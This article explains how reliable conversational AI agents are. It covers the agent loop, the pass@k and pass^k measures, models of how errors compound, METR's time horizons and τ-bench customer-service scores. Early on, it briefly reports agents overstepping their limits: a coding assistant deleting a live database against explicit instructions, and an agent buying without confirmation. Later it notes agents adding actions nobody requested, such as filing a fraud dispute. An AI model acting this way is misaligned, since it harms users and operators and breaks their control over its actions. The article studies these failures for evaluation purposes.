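# Reliability of conversational AI agents that plan, divide tasks and keep memory

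## What these agents do and what counts as reliable

A conversational AI agent is a program that carries out tasks a person describes in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which on its own can only take in text and produce text. The agent's software runs the model in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software performs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a reply and stops. Such agents now write software, search the web and handle bookings, orders and refunds.

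Because an agent acts, its mistakes can do more harm than a wrong answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Researchers want to know how often such failures happen, how they start and spread, and whether planning and feedback make them rarer.

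### One request through the loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness builds the input and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command". The harness executes the call, adds the output to the input and queries the model again. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's reply. Each action in between is a step, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A trajectory is the full record of a run.

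Suppose a traveller writes to an airline's agent: "Please move my Thursday flight to Friday, keep me in a window seat and get back the fee I paid last time." The harness places this message after the airline's rules, the list of available tools and any earlier conversation.

The model first has to work out what the traveller means. "Last time" could refer to a bag fee or a change fee, and the traveller may have two Thursday bookings. Researchers call a request with such gaps underspecified. A careful agent asks the traveller to clarify instead of guessing.

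The agent then plans the steps: look up the booking, check what the fare allows, find a Friday flight, make the change and deal with the fee. Some agents write the plan down, and Codex has a dedicated tool for updating it. A plan can rest on a false assumption, such as that the ticket can be changed. If the airline forbids changes to basic economy tickets and the customer has one, the right course may be to offer a cancellation and a new booking.

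Decomposition means splitting a goal into subtasks, which here are the flight, the seat and the fee. The choice of seat depends on the flight. If the agent searches for flights without checking for window seats, it can give up the traveller's old seat and rebook them onto a Friday flight that has no window seats left.

To search for flights, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, which are two cities and a date. A single wrong argument is enough to give the wrong results. If the model writes a date in the following week, for example, the tool returns flights for that date without an error message.

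The model then has to interpret the tool's output correctly. For example, the refund tool might return "pending review", and the model might treat the money as already paid.

In the simplest design, an agent's memory is the growing record of messages, calls and results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when the record gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. If the shorter version leaves out the refund's case number, the agent could open a second claim when the traveller writes again on Monday.

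The agent's last step is to reply to the user. It may report that everything is done when the flight has been changed but the new seat is a middle seat and the refund still needs approval. This reply may follow correctly from the refund status that the model misread two stages earlier. Each step's output becomes input for later steps, so an error can appear many steps after it began.

### Where the design came from

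The design took shape in 2022 and 2023. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a Google model called PaLM-540B a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions and the observations they return. A thought only adds text to the model's input, such as a plan or a note on progress. The method beat acting without written thoughts on the paper's tests. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to control other AI models. ChatGPT split the request into subtasks, picked a model for each, collected the results and wrote the reply. Every subtask had a name, a number, a list of the subtasks it depended on and its arguments, with a placeholder for any input that an earlier subtask had yet to produce. AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, chained calls to GPT-4 towards a goal the user chose and added short-term and long-term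 memory. By default the user approved each action. The developers warned on the *Auto-GPT* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software, that running it without approval might make it "run forever", and early users did see it repeat the same subtask in a loop.

These systems mostly got their knowledge of how to act from the prompt. Developers have since moved much of it into training. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a tool and to write the call in a fixed format. It also advised developers to have users confirm purchases, emails and other actions with real effects. OpenAI (2025) later trained o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, to decide when to use a tool as well as how. It did this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.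 Memory has changed too. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes agents with persistent workspaces, where files, logs and reusable procedures outlast any one conversation.

The agent loop has hardly changed, as Bolin's account of Codex shows. But the date of an experiment still matters, because a 2023 result about a model that was only prompted to use tools may not hold for one trained to use them.

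### Counting successes over repeated runs

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators must define success in advance. For the traveller, it might mean a Friday booking, a window seat, one refund claim for the right fee and no other change to the airline's records. Scoring is often all or nothing, so an agent that gets the flight and the fee right but not the window seat has failed.

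The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, because the model normally picks its words partly at random. Turning that randomness off (setting the "temperature" to zero) does not remove the variation. Rabanser and colleagues point to arithmetic rounding and changing server load as remaining causes.

Programmers who test code-writing models have long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. This suits code because automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test with simulated customers, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. This stricter measure suits customer service, where a successful second attempt would not restore a ticket that the first had wrongly cancelled. If eight travellers make the same request to an airline, pass^8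 is the chance that all of them get the right booking.

If an agent succeeds at one task with probability p on every run, and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = p^k  and  pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For k = 1 both equal the success rate. Nobody knows p, so evaluators run the task n times and count c successes. The τ-bench paper gives an unbiased estimate for each quantity:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

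pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas come from drawing k of the n recorded runs at random. C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the chance that all k runs are successes, and C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the chance that all k are failures. Evaluators then average the estimates over tasks. With 10 runs, 8 successes and k = 4, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any draw of four includes a success. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, giving 41% here, because a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

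An average success rate can hide a lot. The three agents below are invented, and all of them succeed 90% of the time.

| Agent | Success rate by task | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| B | 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | nearly 100% | 58% |
| C | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

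For agent A, pass^8 is 0.9^8 = 0.43. For agent B, half the tasks contribute 1 and the other half 0.8^8 = 0.17, which averages to 0.58. For any given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, so raising a published average to the eighth power gives a lower bound on pass^8, not an estimate of it. In practice, agent C's operator can find out which tasks it never completes and send them to a person, but agent A's operator can't do this because agent A may fail on any task.

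All this assumes that runs are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often are not. For instance, an outage in the booking system can make several runs fail at once. When failures cluster like this, pass^k tends to exceed p^k, and a figure from one afternoon's testing may not hold the next day.

The gap between the two measures is wide in practice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.31%, but second on pass^20, at 46.89%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.53%. Someone choosing a model for unattended work would therefore pick differently depending on the measure they used. The pass^20 figures are probably too high, because the paper calculates them by putting observed success rates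 straight into the formula.

Most papers run each task only once, according to Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They collected 60,000 trajectories on a standard set of software repair tasks, using three models and two harnesses, and found that the single-run success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A new agent's lead of two or three points over an old one may therefore be entirely due to chance. The remedy is to run each task more times and report a margin of error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exact sampling variances for the pass@k and pass^k estimators, which evaluators can use to calculate that margin.

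### Four senses of reliability

Reliability involves more than succeeding on repeated runs of an identical task. Rabanser and colleagues drew four properties from how engineers use the word in aviation, nuclear power and car-making. Consistency means the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness means it keeps working when the user words the request differently or a tool returns an error. Predictability means the user can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. Severity, which the paper files under "safety", is how much harm a failure does.

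All of these differ from being good at the task. The paper scores the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², which is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Agent C in the table would score 1, and agent A would score 0.64.

The researchers then measured 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline tasks of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded it five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but reliability, on their combined score, rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout, and smaller models were often at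 least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many had trouble when the instructions were harmlessly reworded.

Results on predictability were mixed. Recent models' stated confidence matches their success rates better than older models' did. On GAIA, though, it was no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, which users need in order to know which answers to check. Newer models also broke the airline's rules less often, and when they did, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

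These results come from one harness per test. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are a generation behind those in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The finding of low consistency is better supported, since the newer test shows the same pattern on different tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave the severity of failures out of their combined score, because an agent that behaves well 99 times and wipes a customer's records on the hundredth would look fine in an average. They think the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its actions. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but an airline would not benefit from letting the same assistant issue refunds unattended.

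### The kinds of evidence

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, they change the state of the world and adapt to what they find. Researchers use several methods to study them. Mathematical models show how fast small error rates would add up over many steps, but real agents may not meet the models' assumptions. In controlled simulations, researchers can repeat the same task and change one condition at a time, but the customer is often played by a language model, which may not behave like a real customer. Researchers can also read through failed trajectories to find the step where things first went wrong, although they have to judge causes after the fact. Experiments that add or remove planning and feedback give the most direct evidence on what helps, for the models and tasks tested. Observing agents in use covers real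 requests with real money at stake, but there is usually no answer key, and a customer whose refund never arrived may leave without reporting it.

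## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate

The simplest model treats a task as a chain of n steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, no step affects any other, and a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

success = p^n

This is the formula for pass^k again, with the steps of one run in place of repeated runs. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time. Setting p^n equal to a chosen level s and solving for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to that level:

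n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step is hard to see in a test of single steps, but over 100 steps an agent with 99% accuracy usually fails, while one with 99.9% usually succeeds.

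### The argument that long outputs are doomed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this calculation in talks in 2023 to argue that language models of the current kind are doomed. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable. The probability that an answer of n tokens is acceptable is then (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that only a redesign of the models could fix this.

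The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds in practice only if e, the probability of an error at each token, is large enough. If e were 1%, a 1,000-token answer would succeed about four times in 100,000, and nobody could use these models to write programs. If e were one in a million, a 10,000-token answer would succeed 99% of the time. The formula gives no practical limit on answer length until someone has measured e, and e has fallen as models have improved.

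The argument also assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly. In practice, some tasks are much harder than others, so errors cluster. Suppose an agent works on 100-step tasks, makes no errors on half of them, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of the tasks rather than the 37% expected if errors were spread evenly.

The weakest premise of LeCun's argument is that no error can be repaired. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run it, read the error message and rewrite the line. An airline's AI agent that searches the wrong date can search again, but if it cancels the wrong ticket, the airline may be unable to restore the ticket. The argument therefore applies best to actions that nobody can undo, and an agent may take only a few of those in a run of several hundred steps.

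### Adding recovery

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. Only the errors it misses count, so

success = (1 − ε(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the effective error rate drops to 0.4% and success rises to about 82%, the same as if it had made 80% fewer errors. In one experiment, a system that used voting among several model calls at every step completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake.

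The 82% figure assumes that checking never introduces errors. If the check also turns 1% of the correct steps into errors, success falls back to about 50%. Because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, even a low rate of false alarms can cancel most of the benefit. The formula also assumes that the check misses errors at random. An agent that took "pending review" to mean "paid" may well make the same mistake when it checks its own work, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones it cannot detect.

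### When one error makes others likelier

The opposite case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out its worst case in 2010. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, measured in the situations the expert gets into. After one mistake, it may reach a situation the expert never met, such as being halfway off the road. Its training included no examples of what to do there, so it may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

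Over T steps, the chance that the program ever leaves the expert's path is at most εT. Once it has left, it can make at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

εT × T = εT²

If the program could return to the path after every mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be about εT. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes, compared with 10 in the worst case. Doubling the length of the task doubles the figure with recovery and quadruples the worst case.

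The bound limits the number of mistakes but not the chance of a flawless run. An agent that errs on 1% of steps before its first error and on 10% afterward still has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, the same as in the simple model. But it makes 4.3 errors on average instead of 1, and over 200 steps it makes about 12 instead of 2. The extra errors make no difference if one error is enough to fail the task, but they matter if the agent could otherwise have recovered or if each one leads the airline to issue another wrong refund.

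Language models fit this picture in one respect, because they read their own earlier output as input. Experiments have found that earlier errors in the input raise a model's error rate, an effect called self-conditioning. Still, εT² is only an upper bound. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed how to lower it by letting the learner act and then having the expert label the situations it reached. If a single mistake does only limited harm, the worst case then grows in proportion to T. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs should help for a similar reason, since the training includes what happens after a mistake.

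### A half-life for agents

Applying these formulas to a real agent requires deciding what counts as a step. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts, where length is the time that people with the right expertise typically need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, run an agent on the same tasks, and fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve of its success rate against task length.

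Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at a given point in a task, given no failure before it. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute of human work the task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

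S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The p^n model can also measure a task in minutes of human work instead of steps, so that p is the agent's chance of getting through each minute's worth of work and n is the number of minutes. Under this model, an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

The model also predicts the horizon for any other success rate q, which is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, because three stretches of work at 80% each have a combined success rate of 0.8³, or 51%. A 90% success rate would require tasks about a seventh as long as the 50% horizon, 99% about a seventieth, and 99.9% about a seven-hundredth.

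Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord's curve also fitted METR's success rates about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. However, Ord compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test. If the constant-hazard model is right, long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

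Human results did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better than agents at correcting their own mistakes. But METR's human curve also pools people of different ability, and Ord noted that such a mixture falls more slowly than any one person's curve would. Ord added in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also make an agent's curve fall more slowly.

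### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, for how the hazard changes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. The extra parameter would improve the fit in any case, but Ord was persuaded because k fell on the same side of 1 for every model. The values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the value for humans was about 0.37.

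For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard is more likely than one with a constant hazard to succeed at tasks longer than that horizon, but less likely to succeed at shorter ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, by Ord's account, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Much useful work requires 99% reliability, but horizons at that level are, in Ord's words, "deeply uncertain" because the data are not enough to show which curve is right.

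Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the falling hazard may be an illusion. METR's data record only the final result of each run, and the long tasks are different tasks from the short ones, so nobody has observed the risk changing during a task. The hazard could appear to fall even if it were constant within each task, for example if half of all tasks were easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half were hard, with a 30% chance.

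| | One-hour tasks | Two-hour tasks | Three-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Hard | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Average | 60% | 45% | 38% |

The average failure rate falls from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third because the hard tasks drop out early, not because the agents improve.

Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from such a mixture. So could METR's logistic curve, as long as the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on that boundary, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes. If the tasks differ enough in difficulty, the hazard could even rise within every task and still produce the same falling curve. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and mixed difficulty, the Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, lower than the typical value for agents. Zhao also cites an anonymous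 paper that independently reached a closely related conclusion.

### What repeated runs can add

Running each task more than once helps separate the two explanations. In the table, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.3², which is 45%. A single run on two-hour tasks has the same success rate, because at a constant hazard two hours carry the same risk in one run as in two. One two-hour run would succeed more often than two one-hour runs if the hazard fell during a task, and less often if it rose. In Zhao's general formula, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t.

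Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any analysis. In the older set, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models. In the newer set, they pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. Zhao treats the lack of a clear sign as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one.

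All of this assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Final results alone are usually not enough to test it, so Zhao checked every step as Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before. The same 24 steps appeared once as a complete task and once as the first half of a 48-step task. Zhao ran 100 such chains eight times at each length.

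The assumption failed because the model failed more often on the same steps when the task was longer. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In another experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger gap, about 32 percentage points, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

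Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the task as a new task, starting from the correct middle value, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

Checking every step also showed how errors accumulated within a run, without relying on the prefix assumption. If the risk of error were the same at every step, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the measured rate for all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below that square, so on at least some chains errors accumulated faster in the second half.

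This result comes from two small models doing sums, with no tools and no user. It still undermines the assumption of a fixed probability p per step, because the same step became harder when the task around it grew. It also suggests breaking a long task into short ones and verifying the result of each, though an agent would need some way to do that verification.

### METR's horizons and conversations

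METR (2026) estimated in January that agents' 50% horizon had been doubling about every six and a half months. It had chosen its tasks to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, and the newest models could complete all but a few of them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. An agent with a very long 50% horizon can still have a short 99% horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon were 24 hours, its 99% horizon would be 21 minutes under a constant hazard and little more than a minute under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

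The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences in speed between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

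The measure also works best where a program can check the answer. METR's update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements.

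Conversations differ from METR's tasks in ways that affect the terms of the formulas. A software task usually comes with full instructions, but the traveller may mention the window seat only in a third message, or never say which fee "last time" refers to. The agent can then carry out every step correctly and still do the wrong thing. A coding agent can also run tests that expose its mistakes, whereas the airline's search tool returns flights for the wrong date without a warning, so a conversational agent probably repairs a smaller share of its errors. However, a customer who reads the reply may notice the wrong date, a form of recovery that is not available in METR's tasks.

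Human time is also a poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for AI varies with human time on 228 of METR's tasks. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Many customer requests probably take a clerk about that long, so a long time horizon on software tasks does not imply that a model will handle a five-minute refund almost perfectly.

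The formulas show why small error rates matter so much over long runs, and why catching errors can help as much as avoiding them, but the rates themselves have to be measured. For an airline's agent, someone would have to measure how often a turn goes wrong, how often the agent or the customer notices, and how an unnoticed error affects later turns. Zhao recommends that benchmark designers record whether each run is still correct at preset checkpoints. In the traveller's case, those could come after the agent has found the right booking and after it has chosen a Friday flight.

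## Repeated runs of simulated customer service

To measure how often conversations go wrong, researchers have to repeat the same conversation many times, which would be slow and expensive with real customers. τ-bench uses a language model to play the customer and a program to grade the agent. Yao and colleagues built it in 2024 at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and it has become a standard test of such agents.

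### How a τ-bench task works

τ-bench has two settings, an airline and an online shop. Each has a database, a set of tools and a written policy. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of its 13 tools change the database, for example by cancelling a reservation, and the other seven leave it as it is. The shop has 15 tools, and seven of them make changes.

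The policy sets out what the agent may do. The tools enforce some of its rules. For example, the agent gets an error message if it tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy text. The airline's baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for because the booking tool does not check.

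The simulated user is a second language model, originally GPT-4, which follows an instruction hidden from the agent. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Davis must raise both requests together. If the shop allows only one, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know the saving either way. The instruction also describes Davis as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

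The two models exchange messages, with the agent calling tools in between, until the simulated user sends a stop signal. The simulated user receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

A program then makes two checks, and the run passes only if both succeed. The final database must match the one correct outcome, which here is the bottle returned and nothing else changed. The agent's messages must also contain any information the customer asked for, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The checks don't depend on how the agent phrases its messages or looks things up, which makes the grading fast and objective. But Yao and colleagues point out that a run can pass when it should fail. If the agent processes the return without first asking Davis to confirm, it breaks the policy, but the final database is still correct.

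This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones it rarely or never solved.

The instruction and the starting database stay the same from run to run, so the variation comes from the wording the two models produce. In this test, pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, therefore measures how well an agent copes when the same customer words the same request slightly differently. It does not cover the shared outages that *ReliabilityBench* warns about.

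### Scores since 2024

In 2024, the agent passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks using GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of its day. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and weak on others. It struggled most with reasoning over the database, unusual rules and several requests at once, such as when the traveller asked for a new flight, a window seat and a refund.

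In these tasks, only the agent can change anything. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, according to the *news* page of Victor Barres, one of its creators. τ²-bench added a telephone company's support desk, where the simulated user also has tools. For example, the user may have to change a setting on the phone, so the agent has to give clear directions and check whether they worked.

AI models soon passed most of the telecom tasks. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, reports that GPT-5 passed 94% of them, compared with 83% of the shop tasks and 58% of the airline tasks. By late November 2026, the top score was 99.1% on the *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two models shared that score and a third had 98.8%, so the test can no longer separate the leading models.

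Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. The company corrected many of the old tasks and added banking as a fourth setting, bringing the total to 375 tasks, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). It also added a version with spoken conversations.

### When the agent has to find the rules

An airline agent in τ-bench gets the whole policy in its prompt. Real companies spread their rules over many documents, and the bank tasks, which Sierra calls τ-Knowledge, do the same. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes 698 documents on accounts, cards, disputes and internal procedures. On average, a task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, though some tasks take as many as 33 calls. According to Inspect Evals, the agent also has to find many of its tools in the documents and unlock them before it can call them.

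In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The agent has to find the policies for both requests, notice that they affect each other and take the steps in the right order. If it gets the order wrong, the final database is wrong and the run fails. Later in the task, the agent also has to reject a claim by the customer that contradicts the policy.

| Date | Best model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
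|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The first two rows are Sierra's results. The third comes from Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, where Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind Qwen3.8 Max. Artificial Analysis ran the tasks itself and ranks models on a single score, so its figure may not be exactly comparable with Sierra's and has no matching pass^4. Some of the rise between March and May may come from a higher reasoning setting, since Sierra ran GPT-5.2 on "high" and GPT-5.5 on "xhigh".

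Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that, if one run of a task succeeds, three more will too. That chance rose from 36% in March to 55% in May. The best agent solved more tasks and repeated its successes more often, but after one success, at least one of the three further runs still failed nearly half the time.

At launch, giving the agent the relevant documents raised pass^1 only to about 40%, so about a fifth of its failures came from not finding them. The rest came from misreading the documents, drawing the wrong conclusion or taking the wrong action. Newer models have passed 40% while doing their own searching, so they must also be better at applying the rules they find.

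Sierra also found that weak agents searched once at the start and then worked with whatever they had found, while strong agents searched again when the customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its searches were more precise. Many models also did the right thing and then added something nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. The models differ in many other ways too, so these comparisons do not prove that copying strong agents' search habits would improve a weak agent.

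In the spoken version, τ-Voice, a simulated caller has an accent, a noisy background and a poor connection, and sometimes interrupts. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement (2026) gives success rates of 31 to 51% for three companies' voice agents with clean audio and 26 to 38% under realistic conditions. Text agents scored about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. Identity checks were the main obstacle, because an agent that misheard one letter of a name or email address could not continue. Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that do not reason at length.

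### The Princeton metrics

Sierra's scores measure only whether agents succeed and how often they repeat a success. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, also measured robustness, predictability and severity on the airline tasks and on GAIA. They calculated twelve metrics for each of 15 models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table combines two metrics that compare the agent's actions between runs.

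| Property | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Actions | Whether runs use the same mix of actions and, separately, the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Formats | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change, divided by normal accuracy |
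| | Rewording | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a successful run had higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Severity | Compliance | The share of runs that break no rule |
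| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and discrimination.

Outcome consistency comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result. If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

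1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The researchers put each task's observed success rate into this formula and average the results over tasks. The study ran each task five times, so a task scores 1 if all the runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

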